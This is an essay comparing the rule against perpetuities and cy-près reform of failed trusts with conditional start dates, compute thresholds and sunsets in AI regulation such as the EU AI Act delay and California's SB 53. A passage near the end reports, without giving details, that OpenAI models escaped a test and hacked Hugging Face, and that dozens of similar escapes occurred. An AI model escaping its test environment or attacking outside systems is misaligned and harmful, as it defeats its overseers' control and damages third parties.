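In 1986, the year of the Uniform Act, Congress enacted the generation-skipping transfer tax. Wealthy families had been avoiding estate tax by leaving each generation only the income from a trust, so no taxable property passed at death. The new law taxed the property as it moved down each generation. But it exempted the first $1 million from each giver, an amount that later rose, and did not limit how long an exempt trust could last. State perpetuities law therefore determined how long a family could avoid the tax, and states could attract trust business by letting trusts last longer.

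Because the tax and the ninety-year rule arrived together, we cannot tell from their timing which one mattered more. Idaho, South Dakota and Wisconsin are more informative because they already allowed perpetual trusts before 1986, and people seldom created them. In *Perpetuities or Taxes?* (2006), Schanzenbach and Sitkoff found that before the tax, a state gained no extra trust business by abolishing the rule against perpetuities. Their earlier study had found a substantial gain for states that abolished it between 1986 and 2003. Sitkoff puts the total at roughly $100 billion, though the two researchers could not tell how much of it was in perpetual trusts.

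*How Important Are Perpetual Tax Savings?* estimates that the tax benefit is modest, between 9 and 25 per cent of just one component of the cost in representative cases. But a modest benefit may be enough reason to move a trust when moving it is easy. Dukeminier and Krier describe a South Dakota company that keeps the books and executes the trades while the family retains its own lawyer and investment manager elsewhere.

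Their lists of statutes also allow a rough check on the ninety-year rule's influence. By 2003, twenty-six states had adopted the rule at some point, and seven of them had since abolished the limit for trusts or greatly lengthened it. (This leaves out Nevada, where voters rejected the change.) Twenty-one other states had neither adopted the rule nor already allowed perpetual trusts, and nine of those had abolished or lengthened their limits. There is no sign in these small numbers that states with the ninety-year rule were quicker to abandon their limits.

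The tax therefore seems to have been the main cause. The fixed number probably affected how Florida changed its period more than whether it did, by giving the state a figure to raise. England, which has no such tax, also lengthened its period, but to a length that lawyers could already achieve.

Scholars still disagree about whether the result is harmful. Kades (2023), in *One Trust, Two Taxes*, regards the end of the rule as a threat to democracy. Crawford (2012), in *Who is Afraid of Perpetual Trusts?*, replies to Waggoner that the legal system has too little experience of perpetual trusts to judge them, and proposes to "wait and see". But the wait-and-see doctrine always had a deadline, which a perpetual trust lacks.

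### Back to generations

The American Law Institute has since returned to a limit based on people. Waggoner (2010), in *The American Law Institute Proposes a New Approach to Perpetuities*, reports that the Restatement (Third) would limit a giver's control to two younger generations. A giver's fund could benefit the giver's child and all of that child's children, whenever they are born. This removes an oddity of the common law period, which can count a sister as a measuring life but exclude her younger brother.

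Waggoner had considered a generational limit in 1986 but rejected it as too complex, especially for trusts that do not follow family lines. He also did not want to make competent lawyers relearn the subject. Shepard, in *Which the Deader Hand?*, objects to the proposal itself, arguing that the rule addressed the problems of a very different age and that modern property law handles most of them in other ways. Shepard also notes that more than half the states had already abandoned the rule, in effect or entirely. Someone can defend a two-generation limit by pointing to what a giver knows, but that has not made legislatures want one.

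### An event, a date, or both

Anyone who drafts a conditional clause faces the same choice. Suppose a legislature requires developers to file safety reports on their AI models, and wants the requirement to lapse once the technology has moved beyond what the legislators studied. It could end the requirement two years after developers withdraw the last model that was on sale when the legislature voted. Like lives in being plus twenty-one years, this period ends a fixed number of years after an event. The legislature could instead end the requirement on 1 January 2032, or on whichever date comes first.

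Using an event to end the wait most closely matches the limits of what the legislators knew. The rule ends early if developers replace their models quickly and lasts longer if progress slows. But officials have to define the event and watch for it, and it may never happen. Measuring by lives avoided that last problem because everybody dies. Nadler recounts the case of a testator whose trustee was to work some gravel pits until they were exhausted and then divide the land among the heirs. The pits would have lasted four years at the normal rate and actually lasted six, but the gift was void because they might have lasted fifty.

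Checking whether a fixed date has passed requires no investigation, but someone has to guess how long the wait should be. The Uniform Act's drafters could rely on census figures for the lifespans of millions of people. Nobody has comparable figures for how long an AI model stays in use or how long a technical standard takes to write. A date is also easy to move, as the EU showed when it postponed its high-risk duties, though moving it requires a public decision. If the waiting period is tied to an event instead, a company or an official can extend it without announcing it, by delaying the event or denying that it has happened.

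A backstop date limits that kind of delay while still letting the clause respond to events. Under the Uniform Act, a gift needs to satisfy only one of two tests, so the more generous one governs. A clause meant to prevent delay needs the stricter rule, so it has to say "whichever comes first". Even with that wording, once people expect the event to come after the backstop, only the backstop matters, and those who want more time will lobby to move it. Some drafters prefer fixed dates from the start. The EU eventually adopted them, and Microsoft and OpenAI have put them in their contract.

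A generous margin is also harder to justify for an AI clause than for a trust. Waggoner argued that the unused years at the end of a waiting period do no harm, because the daughter takes her share at 25 however many years remain. The same is true of a safety duty that begins when a standard is ready, provided the standard arrives early. If the standard is late, every additional year before the backstop is a year without the duty. A sunset date has no unused years, because the rule binds people until that date.

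### What could serve as a measuring life

A person's lifetime is a good measure of how long to wait before judging a clause. The person is already alive when the clause takes effect and can be named in it. Their death is certain, happens only once and leaves a public record, and the people who would gain from an early or late death cannot lawfully arrange it.

Measuring the waiting period by a generation of AI models comes closest to the original reason for measuring by lives, because legislators can study the models that exist when they vote. The term "generation" is too loose on its own, since each company decides whether to call a release a new model or a minor update. The clause could name particular models in an annex, much as a careful lawyer names the people whose lives will measure a trust. Developers would still control when the period ended. A company that wanted the reporting rule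 to lapse could withdraw its old model early, and a company that benefited from the rule could keep one on sale for a handful of customers. Some models would never be fully withdrawn, because their developers have released them for public download and copies will go on running. A model generation is therefore usable only with a precise definition of withdrawal and a backstop date.

The publication of a standard is much easier to prove, since the document is dated. It is also a useful guide to timing, because companies can hardly follow technical requirements that nobody has written. But an unwritten standard is more like an unborn child than a life in being. It may never appear, and if the companies that must follow it also help to write it, they can gain time by working slowly. Publication shows that people are ready to comply, which makes it a reasonable trigger for a duty. It is a much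 weaker guide to when a rule has become outdated, because a standard can appear on schedule and describe models that developers have already replaced.

A company's lead over its rivals is the weakest substitute for a measuring life. Suppose a company promises to delay risky features while it is at least six months ahead. Outsiders can compare released models, but the lead may depend on unreleased ones, and different tests may put different companies in front. Unlike a measuring life, which ends only once, the lead can disappear in March and return in June, so the clause would have to specify whether the promise revives. The company that wants to be released from the promise is also usually best placed to claim that its lead has gone. An outside body could measure the lead on dates fixed in advance, and the promise could end only after two consecutive findings that it was below six months.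 The waiting period would then depend mostly on those dates and the outside body, as a trust's waiting period depended on a measuring life.

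## How courts reform a gift that has failed

Cy-près reform, from a French phrase for "as near as possible", is a court's rewriting of a failed gift. The court changes the gift only as much as needed to bring it within the time limit, usually by lowering an age or shortening a term of years.

### From forty to twenty-one

An early American example is *Edgerly v. Barker* (1891), from New Hampshire. Barker left annuities and other support to his son and daughter, and most of his estate to his grandchildren, who would receive it when the youngest turned forty. The son was 35 and had five children, but he might have more. A grandchild born after Barker's death could turn forty long after the permitted period had ended. The son argued that the gift was therefore void and that the property should pass to him and his sister.

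The court gave the property to the grandchildren at 21 instead of 40. Barker had wanted them to have the estate and to wait for it. The court treated the first wish as the main one, because the will showed just as clearly that the bulk of the estate should not go to his son and daughter. The gift would have been valid if Barker had written "twenty-one", so the court removed only the last nineteen years, which were too remote.

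The judges had older precedents for this. In an English case of 1716, a man had tried to leave land to his godson, Matthew Humberston, for life, then to the godson's eldest son for life, and so on down the generations, with about fifty other Humberstons next in line. The Lord Chancellor let the sons already born take the life interests the man had intended for them. He gave unborn sons a fuller form of ownership, which the law allowed and which would normally pass down the same family line.

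*Edgerly* also shows the limits of reform. The trustees wanted the judges to treat the grandchildren as owners from the start, which would have satisfied the rule. The court refused, because the children of a grandchild who died before the distribution might then have lost what Barker meant them to have. The judges also accepted that a giver can rule out reform by writing that the whole gift should fail if any part cannot take effect, but nothing in Barker's will suggested he wanted this.

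### Section 3 of the Uniform Act

Section 3 of the Uniform Statutory Rule Against Perpetuities makes this practice a duty. Massachusetts enacted it as *Mass. General Laws c.190B § 2-903*. The process starts when an "interested person" petitions the court. According to the official comment, this person would often be the trustee, who needs to know whom to pay.

The court must then reform the gift in the way that "most closely approximates the transferor's manifested plan of distribution" and fits within ninety years. Because the plan must be "manifested", the judge looks to the document, not to the giver's private hopes. The court has no discretion to leave the gift void, which also ends the older doctrine of infectious invalidity, under which one void gift could invalidate connected gifts that were otherwise valid.

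Normally nobody can petition until the ninety years have passed and the gift has become invalid. Waggoner gives the example of a trust that pays income to A, then to A's children, then to A's grandchildren, and divides the capital among A's living descendants when the last grandchild dies. Some grandchildren will probably still be alive on the ninetieth anniversary of the giver's death. The court should then divide the capital as if the last grandchild had died that day, which changes the date of the division but keeps the gift in the same family line.

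Section 3 allows an earlier petition in two situations. One is when some members of a group are ready to take their shares of a gift, but another member might still make the whole gift invalid. Suppose the gift is to A's children who reach thirty. When A dies, two of them are over thirty, but the ninety years will end before the third turns thirty. The court can lower the required age for the third child to one that child can reach in time, and the other two can each collect a third of the fund immediately. Waggoner admits that this is unlikely, since the youngest child would have to be born more than sixty years after the giver died.

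In the other situation, the gift can vest only after the ninety years. For example, it might divide a fund among the giver's descendants a century after the giver's death. A court can cut the hundred years to ninety as soon as someone asks.

States have since changed the time limit but kept the method. The Montana Code Annotated's *72-2-1004. Reformation* (2025) keeps the limit at ninety years, while the Arizona Legislature's *14-2903. Reformation of a disposition plan; conditions* allows five hundred. But Arizona's rule for gifts that are certain to vest late still uses ninety years. Read literally, it requires a court to reform a hundred-year gift to fit within five hundred years, even though the gift already fits.

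### Two powers that look similar

Courts also use cy-près to change the purpose of charitable trusts. A charitable trust can last forever, so the usual problem is that its purpose has become impossible or unlawful. The court then chooses another purpose close to the original. *Edgerly* mentions a gift to a church that practised polygamy, which the courts applied to lawful uses. Perpetuities reform instead changes the timing of a gift and keeps its purpose and beneficiaries. A judge reforming T's fund could not, for example, give the money to a needier cousin.

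Courts can also correct mistakes in wills and trusts under the Uniform Probate Code, a model law on inheritance (*Section 2-805. Reformation to Correct Mistakes*, 2015). A court may change even clear wording, but only on "clear and convincing evidence" of what the giver intended and of a mistake that affected the text. Section 3 of the perpetuities Act doesn't require proof of a mistake, only that the gift has exceeded the time limit or, in the two special situations, that it might or must do so.

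### What happens to A's child

In the last version of T's fund, A's only child was born after T's death and was two when A died, too young to reach 25 within the twenty-one years.

A court following *Edgerly* would lower the age to 21. The case note *Future Interests-Rule Against Perpetuities* records that Mississippi's supreme court did this in *Carter v. Berry* (1962) for a very similar trust, which was to end when the youngest grandchild turned 25. In New York, *N.Y. Estates, Powers & Trusts Law Section 9-1.2* automatically reduces any excessive age to 21, so no judge has to choose the number.

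If the reform happens when T dies, 21 is the highest safe age, because A might die leaving a newborn. But once A has died and the child is known to be two, 23 would also work. Section 4 of England's 1964 Act, headed *Reduction of age and exclusion of class members to avoid remoteness*, uses these later facts to substitute the nearest age that would save the gift. Under the Uniform Act's ninety-year wait, the gift needs no reform.

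| Approach | When the age changes | Age at which the child takes the fund | Years after A's death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reform at once, as in *Edgerly* or New York | At T's death | 21 | 19 |
| England's 1964 Act | At A's death | 23 | 21 |
| Uniform Act | Never | 25 | 23 |

All three give the fund to the person T chose. The later the law intervenes, the closer the child's age is to the age set in the will.

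Lowering an age cannot rescue every gift. If a fund is for all of a settlor's nieces who qualify as barristers, English law can exclude those who have not qualified by the end of the period and let the others share the fund, unless that would leave nobody in the group. A gift to A's first child to become a doctor is harder to rescue. An age requirement can be lowered from 25 to 23, but a requirement to qualify as a doctor cannot be reduced in the same way, and section 4 offers no substitute.

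### Reform at once or after the wait

Under immediate reform, a court can rewrite a gift as soon as someone shows that it breaks the common law rule. Under deferred reform, the court normally waits to see whether the gift resolves itself. The Uniform Act's drafting committee discussed immediate reform at length and rejected it.

The first reason for deferring reform was the cost of litigation. Immediate reform requires a lawsuit over a defective gift even if the gift would have caused no trouble. Waggoner expected deferral to prevent nearly all of these suits because most gifts vest or end long before the period runs out.

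The second was that judges were changing too much. Waggoner found that almost all the immediate-reform cases concerned ages above 21, and that the courts lowered them to 21. In the original version of T's fund, A's ten-year-old daughter would turn 25 well within any permitted period. A court that lowered the age to 21 at the outset would give her the right to her share four years earlier than T wanted, to solve a problem that would probably never arise.

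Browder (1963), in *Construction, Reformation, and the Rule Against Perpetuities*, supported reform when most attention was on wait-and-see. Browder proposed that courts insert the kind of protective clause a careful lawyer would have included, rather than lower the ages in the gift. Waggoner agreed that this would be better but knew of no court that had done it by 1988. It would also produce roughly the waiting period that the Uniform Act gives without a lawsuit. But the Act's official comment recommends the method for gifts made before a state adopted the Act, since those gifts don't get the ninety-year wait.

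Immediate reform can give the court better evidence, since the lawyer who wrote the will may still be alive to testify. It also lets the family learn the new terms soon after the death instead of living with a possible defect. Dukeminier defended wait-and-see for years but had largely come to favor immediate reform by 1987.

Courts may reform a gift immediately, but people often sue much later. In *Yowell v. Granite Operating Company* (2020), the Supreme Court of Texas considered a royalty that a company had kept when it transferred a 1986 oil and gas lease. The royalty would also apply to any new lease that the buyer or its successors obtained on the same land. This extension broke the rule, because the old lease could continue indefinitely while it produced oil or gas. The dispute concerned a new lease signed in 2007. A lower court had refused to reform the royalty, partly because a four-year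 time limit for lawsuits had passed. The supreme court held that no such limit applied, because under the Texas statute a court "shall" reform an interest that violates the rule. It sent the case back, and Blakey (2021) reports that the lower court then decided the royalty could be reformed. The judges were looking for the intention behind a document more than thirty years old, so immediate reform had lost much of its advantage in evidence.

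The Uniform Act would not have covered that royalty, because it excludes most commercial transactions. Its drafters thought a period based on family lifetimes made no sense for such transactions.

Some statutes combine the two approaches. Vermont Statutes' *§ 501 Reformation of interests violating rule against perpetuities* requires courts to reform any interest that would violate the rule. Like Pennsylvania's statute, it measures the period by actual events, so a court need not lower the daughter's age to guard against a sibling who is never born.

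For family trusts, deferral looks like the better choice because it avoids both the lawsuit and the unnecessary change. Its weakness is that courts have not yet handled the ordinary case under section 3. The Act applies only to gifts made after a state adopts it, so the first ninety-year periods cannot end before 2076.

### Are the judges writing the will?

The *Edgerly* court reasoned that refusing to lower the age would have altered Barker's will, because the judges found in it an implied wish that his instructions should take effect as far as possible. Lowering the age therefore carried out the will he did make, and the judges did not need to decide what he would have made if he had known about the time limit. This was their answer to the obvious objection to reform, that a judge has no business making a will for someone else.

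This is partly a fiction, because Barker had probably never thought about the question. The stronger reply is that giving the estate to his grandchildren nineteen years early departed much less from his plan than leaving the gift unreformed. Without reform, the estate would have gone to the two people from whom he had deliberately withheld it.

Other judges wanted the same result but doubted that they had the power. A dissenting judge in the New Jersey Court of Errors and Appeals wrote in 1924 that he would be "glad" to see the court change an age from 25 to 21, if he "thought it legally allowable". A statute that requires reform settles that doubt, but the judge must still decide what the closest version is.

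Another objection is that evidence of the giver's wishes will be gone after several decades. Waggoner called the idea of courts trying "to probe the minds of long-dead transferors" an "imaginary horrible", because givers set out their plans in the document. To reform the gift, the judge needs only that plan and the ninety-year limit.

That is convincing when the problem is an age or a date, as in all of Waggoner's examples. It is less convincing when the court has to rank the giver's wishes. The *Edgerly* judges said the will was sufficient evidence, but they also discussed the ages of Barker's children, his son's long marriage and Barker's 1886 changes to the will. They suggested that Barker may have feared his family would become a public charge. They were writing four years after his death. A court deciding in 2076 whether a giver cared more about the medical profession or about A's children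 might have much less evidence.

### The savings clause

A lawyer can avoid relying on a court by including a savings clause, which sets a deadline certain to satisfy the common law rule and specifies who takes the property if the gift is still unresolved by then. T could have added that, 21 years after the death of the last survivor of A and any of A's descendants living at T's death, the trustee must give the remaining capital to A's children then living. A's child would have received the fund at 23, as under the English Act, without anyone going to court. The clause could also have given the money to a charity if none of A's children were living at the deadline.

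In most trusts the savings clause never operates, because the gifts are settled long before its deadline. Waggoner describes wait-and-see as a savings clause that the law supplies to people whose lawyers forgot one. The waiting period takes the place of the clause's deadline, and reform by a court takes the place of its named recipient. The judge therefore has to infer a choice that T would have made in advance in a savings clause.

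*Estate Planning and the Reality of Perpetuities Problems Today* (Becker, 1986) warns against relying on either method. Becker believed, from years of informal conversations, that many lawyers put a savings clause in every document and then ignored the rule. Some savings clauses end all the trusts in a document on one date, which might give a large sum to a beneficiary who cannot manage money. Becker preferred to make each gift comply on its own terms, but many lawyers lacked the skill to do this. In 1961 California's supreme court held that a lawyer who had drafted an invalid gift had not fallen below the ordinary standard of the profession.

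A common way to set the deadline is a royal lives clause, which uses a monarch's descendants as measuring lives because their births and deaths are easy to trace. Disney included one in a 2023 agreement with the Reedy Creek Improvement District, the local government for the land around Walt Disney World in Florida. The agreement was to last forever, but if the rule against perpetuities prevented that, it would end 21 years after the death of the last survivor of King Charles III's descendants alive at the time. His youngest grandchild was one year old, so the fallback term could easily have lasted a century. A court that found the permanent term invalid could have applied the fallback already written in the agreement. The clause did not need to name a recipient, because the restrictions on the land would end when the term did.

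### What reform depends on

Courts can reform failed trusts because six conditions usually hold, though an AI clause may lack several of them:

1. **A discoverable purpose.** The court could shorten Barker's forty years because his will showed whom he wanted to benefit. If a document gives only a condition and no sign of what it was for, a judge cannot tell which change comes closest.
2. **A court with power over the asset.** The trustee has to distribute the fund on the new terms, even if the relatives who lose by them object.
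3. **A person entitled to sue.** Section 3 does nothing until someone petitions. A trustee has a reason to do so, and so does a beneficiary whose share is at risk.
4. **An asset that still exists.** Lowering the age to 21 helps A's child only if the trustee still has the money.
5. **A definite time for judgment.** The ninetieth anniversary tells everyone when an unresolved gift has failed. Without such a date, the people who benefit from delay can always say that it is too early to decide.
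6. **A giver who can no longer change the text.** The giver is usually dead, so the court's version is final. A living giver who can revoke a trust can simply rewrite it, and Waggoner notes that the ninety years do not start until that power ends.

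## Conditional start dates, thresholds and sunsets in AI laws

Lawmakers can risk writing a rule whose start, scope or end depends on something they do not yet know, because a legislature can amend the rule whenever it has the votes, whereas nobody can amend a will after its maker has died. American courts decided long ago that the Constitution allows such rules.

### Laws that depend on a future fact

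The leading case is *Field v. Clark* (1892). The Tariff Act of 1890 let sugar, coffee, tea and hides into the United States duty-free, but required the president to suspend the exemption for any country whose own duties on American goods he found "unequal and unreasonable". Importers argued that Congress had handed its lawmaking power to the president. The Supreme Court disagreed, citing an older Pennsylvania case for the rule that a legislature cannot delegate the power to make a law, but "can make a law to delegate a power to determine some fact" on which the law depends.

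Justice Lamar and Chief Justice Fuller thought this clause did give the president legislative power. They had a point, since deciding whether a foreign duty is unreasonable takes more than looking up a fact.

The Court went further in *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928). Congress had let the president raise or lower a duty by up to half, to match the difference between American and foreign production costs. President Coolidge used this power to raise the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six. Chief Justice Taft upheld the increase because Congress had given the president an "intelligible principle" to follow. He added that if Congress cannot tell in advance when a law should take effect, it may let an official decide when the conditions are right. That reasoning would readily cover an AI law that starts when an agency finds that technical standards are available.

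Trigger laws are a more extreme case, because nobody can enforce them when they pass. On 24 June 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. Thirteen states had already passed bans designed to take effect if it did. South Dakota passed its ban in 2005 and Louisiana in 2006.

A judge applying Gray's test to the South Dakota law in 2005 would have rejected it, because the Supreme Court might have overruled its precedents at any time or never, and the law had no backstop date. The wait turned out to be 17 years, which is less than the 21 years that the common law allows when there is no relevant life to measure by.

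The trigger was a public event, but officials still disagreed about when it had occurred. Some bans applied at once. The Supreme Court issued its formal judgment on 26 July, a month after the opinion, and Texas's ban began thirty days after that judgment. North Dakota's attorney general certified within days of the opinion that the trigger had occurred. A state judge blocked the ban shortly before it was due to start, because the attorney general had acted before the formal judgment existed. Drafters of an AI law need to be precise about when a technical standard counts as "available", since lawyers can disagree by a month even about the date of a Supreme Court decision.

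### The EU's high-risk rules

The AI Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its main duties on high-risk systems. The technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise those companies.

The European Commission responded on 19 November 2025 by proposing the conditional start date described earlier. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes the mechanism and the reactions to it. The rules would have applied to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, six months after the Commission found that standards or similar tools were available, and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, twelve months after. They would have applied by 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively at the latest.

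The trigger could have changed the start dates only for a limited time. For stand-alone systems, a Commission decision after 2 June 2027 would have had no effect, because the backstop would have arrived before the six months were up. For AI in regulated products, the last day a decision could have had an effect was 2 August 2027. The trigger would have brought the duties forward if the standards had come early, but companies would have had to comply without standards if they had come late.

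Businesses wanted a delay but disagreed about its form. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the start date linked to standards and official guidance. Two telecommunications groups, Connect Europe and GSMA, asked for a full year after the standards were in place. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, preferred to turn the two backstops into fixed deadlines. They probably differed because a small firm without a compliance department needs a standard to follow, while a large one can work towards a date if it knows it won't change.

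Outside business, the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, supported the link to standards. The consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about any delay. Campaign groups and citizens who answered the Commission's consultation disputed the need for a delay.

Parliament and the Council chose the fixed dates. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council agreed on 29 June, and the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) records that the regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. That was six days before the old deadline of 2 August. If the process had taken a week longer, the high-risk duties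 would have started on that date with the supporting standards still unfinished.

According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original date had become too costly to keep because standards, guidance and national authorities were late. The legislators told the Commission to have the supporting measures ready "in due time", for legal certainty and to avoid more delays.

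This reversed the Commission's proposal, under which the duties would have waited for the standards, up to a limit. Under the enacted text, the standards are supposed to be ready in time, but companies must comply on the fixed dates even if the standards are late. The European Parliament and Council did set deadlines for some of the guidance, requiring the Commission to publish guidelines on the overlap with product-safety law by 1 August 2027 and guidance on monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027. But guidance cannot fully replace a standard, and for some of the standards that companies want, they asked in the preamble only that the standards bodies work "without undue delay".

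A judge applying the possibilities test at signing would have approved every version of this clause, because the original and enacted dates were all certain to arrive and the Commission's trigger had backstops. Yet the original date failed, because whether companies could comply depended on something the date was not tied to. The possibilities test would have missed this because it detects uncertainty about when a duty will start, not about whether anyone will be ready.

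The new dates could fail in the same way. They give the standards bodies another sixteen months for stand-alone systems and twenty-four for products, which may well be enough. But if the standards are late again, the legislature will again have to choose between enforcing the rules on unprepared companies and postponing them, and everyone now knows that it postponed them last time. Under the Commission's version, the rules would at least have applied earlier to companies whose standards were ready, instead of giving everyone the longest wait.

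The postponement also has effects after the new start date, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has a grace period. The legislators clarified that this covers a whole type and model. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a hiring tool on 1 December 2027 can therefore keep selling units after the duties begin, with no additional obligations, as long as it leaves the design unchanged. A later start date lets more designs qualify for this exemption. Each extra month can leave people with an older system that never had to meet the new rules, whereas the unused years at the end of a family trust's waiting period harm nobody.

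Nobody calculated in advance how much the delay might harm people who get the protections later. Niestadt reports that the Commission estimated only the savings to businesses from changing the timeline, which it put at between €68 million and €204 million. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it regarded the amendments as technical.

The same regulation shows that a shorter wait can work when compliance depends on fewer other bodies. The AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that machines can recognise them. For systems on sale before 2 August 2026, the Commission proposed a six-month transition, and the technology companies' association wanted six months more. The legislators cut the transition to four months, so the duty applied to those systems from 2 December 2026.

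### Compute thresholds

A duty with a compute threshold begins on its start date but covers only models whose training used more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. Each new model can trigger the duty separately.

The threshold of 10^26 operations entered American policy in October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, a set of American export rules, used the same threshold to identify "controlled models" (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The government rescinded those rules in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, but the threshold remains in state law.

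Computing power is attractive as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using it only as a first filter. Under its proposal, exceeding the threshold should lead to notification and closer examination, which should then determine what safeguards the developer needs. The paper also advises regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures as the technology changes.

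California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good answers) or other material modification. The law imposes duties on developers of these models, and additional duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also uses the 10^26 threshold. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered some models trained to imitate a frontier model (distillation) if the training cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law.

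The EU's threshold of 10^25 is a tenth of the American figure, and it creates only a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. The developer can argue that its model does not pose the risks the law is aimed at. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence, such as the model's abilities and number of users. The EU count includes the computing power used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data.

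These invented models show how later training can matter:

| Model | Original training | Later training | Total | Frontier model in California | Presumed high-impact in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^24 | No | No |
| B | 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| C | 6 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Model C exceeds the American threshold only because of its later training. Model A would exceed the EU threshold if its developer had used another 4 × 10^24 operations to generate training text for it.

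California's definition resembles the common law's conclusive presumption about childbearing, because evidence about what a model can do doesn't change whether the model meets the definition. The EU's definition is closer to England's 1964 reform, which let courts hear evidence about whether a particular person could have children.

### What Anthropic disclosed

When California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, it was reasonable to expect that the most capable models would soon be well above 10^26. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimated that xAI's Grok-3 had passed that level in February 2025, the first in its data to do so. It extrapolated that there would be around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model, but that future models would be much bigger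 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer gave a surprising account of what had happened since. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and adds that public estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high. (The post is mainly about pretraining loss, a different measure that companies might use to pace development.)

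Counting later training, as California does, does not close the gap. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes Anthropic's clarification that its figure already includes training after the initial run. The post also quotes the company as saying that "in many cases they used considerably less" than 10^26.

The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and the statement covers only released Claude models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that the exceptions were Claude Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below the threshold. *my picture of the present in ai* estimates Mythos at about 10^27 operations. It assumes a cluster drawing 300 megawatts, enough for about 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which together could perform about 4 × 10^20 operations a second. Running at 40 per cent of that rate for three months gives 1.3 × 10^27. The chip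 numbers and the three months are assumptions, and Kaplan's remark about outside estimates is a reason to doubt the result. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, Mythos would still be slightly above 10^26.

If so, SB 53 still covers Anthropic as a company, because one model above the threshold is enough to bring a developer under the law. But the duty to publish a report when releasing a model applies only to models above the threshold, which the law calls frontier models, and most of the kinds of safety incident that developers must report also involve a frontier model. A model below the threshold could therefore be among the best in the world at release and still fall outside those duties. A rival that trained efficiently enough could keep all its models below the threshold and escape the law entirely.

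When the law was signed, a court would have had no reason to object to the 10^26 definition, which was clear and easy to apply once someone knew the count. It remains law, and Anthropic's disclosure does not make it legally invalid. But the definition assumed that models near the frontier would need that much computing power, and that assumption has weakened. T chose 25 as the age at which a grandchild might be mature enough to manage money, and legislators chose 10^26 as a sign that a model might be dangerous. Both numbers stand in for something harder to measure, but the typical maturity of a 25-year-old does not change much in a decade.

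The disclosure comes from one company, so it cannot show how many models worldwide have crossed the threshold, but it does show that outsiders cannot easily find out. Legislators who want to judge a threshold by later events need figures from developers, and Anthropic published its statement voluntarily.

Lower thresholds have the opposite problem. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's 10^25 line by the end of 2028. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, criticised a proposed American safety cutoff at the same level because of its cost to smaller developers. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said it was about 100 times below the 10^27 operations associated with leading models. Four days later, Anthropic's statement implied that the gap between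 the cutoff and most of its 2026 models was less than tenfold. That weakens Sacks's comparison but not his concern about smaller companies, which would pay for compliance whichever gap is right.

The EU's threshold has held up better than California's. Any Claude model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP is still presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can also examine powerful models below the threshold. The EU's lower threshold covers more models that turn out to be harmless, but developers can contest the presumption. A badly set threshold therefore creates some extra paperwork in the EU, while in California it can leave a capable model outside the law.

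*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) says in its findings that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Legislators had nevertheless narrowed the bill to win over opponents. The California State Assembly (2025) lists the changes, which included leaving out models below the compute threshold and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust one of the definitions by regulation, so a correction now requires another statute.

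California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting on or before 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developer, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The first report is therefore due within a month of Anthropic's disclosure.

The pressure to strengthen SB 53 arose earlier and for a different reason. OpenAI had opposed the law, but asked California to toughen it after its own models escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November 2026 the state published recommendations that included baseline standards for all AI developers, outside testing and a power to order dangerous models shut down. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework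 is getting even stronger* (2026) presents them partly as a response to dozens of similar escapes. If the legislature adopts standards that apply to every developer, whether a model is above or below the 10^26 threshold will matter less.

### Rules written to expire

If the legislature ignores California's yearly review, the definition stays in place. A sunset clause gives legislators a stronger reason to act, because the rule ends if they do nothing.

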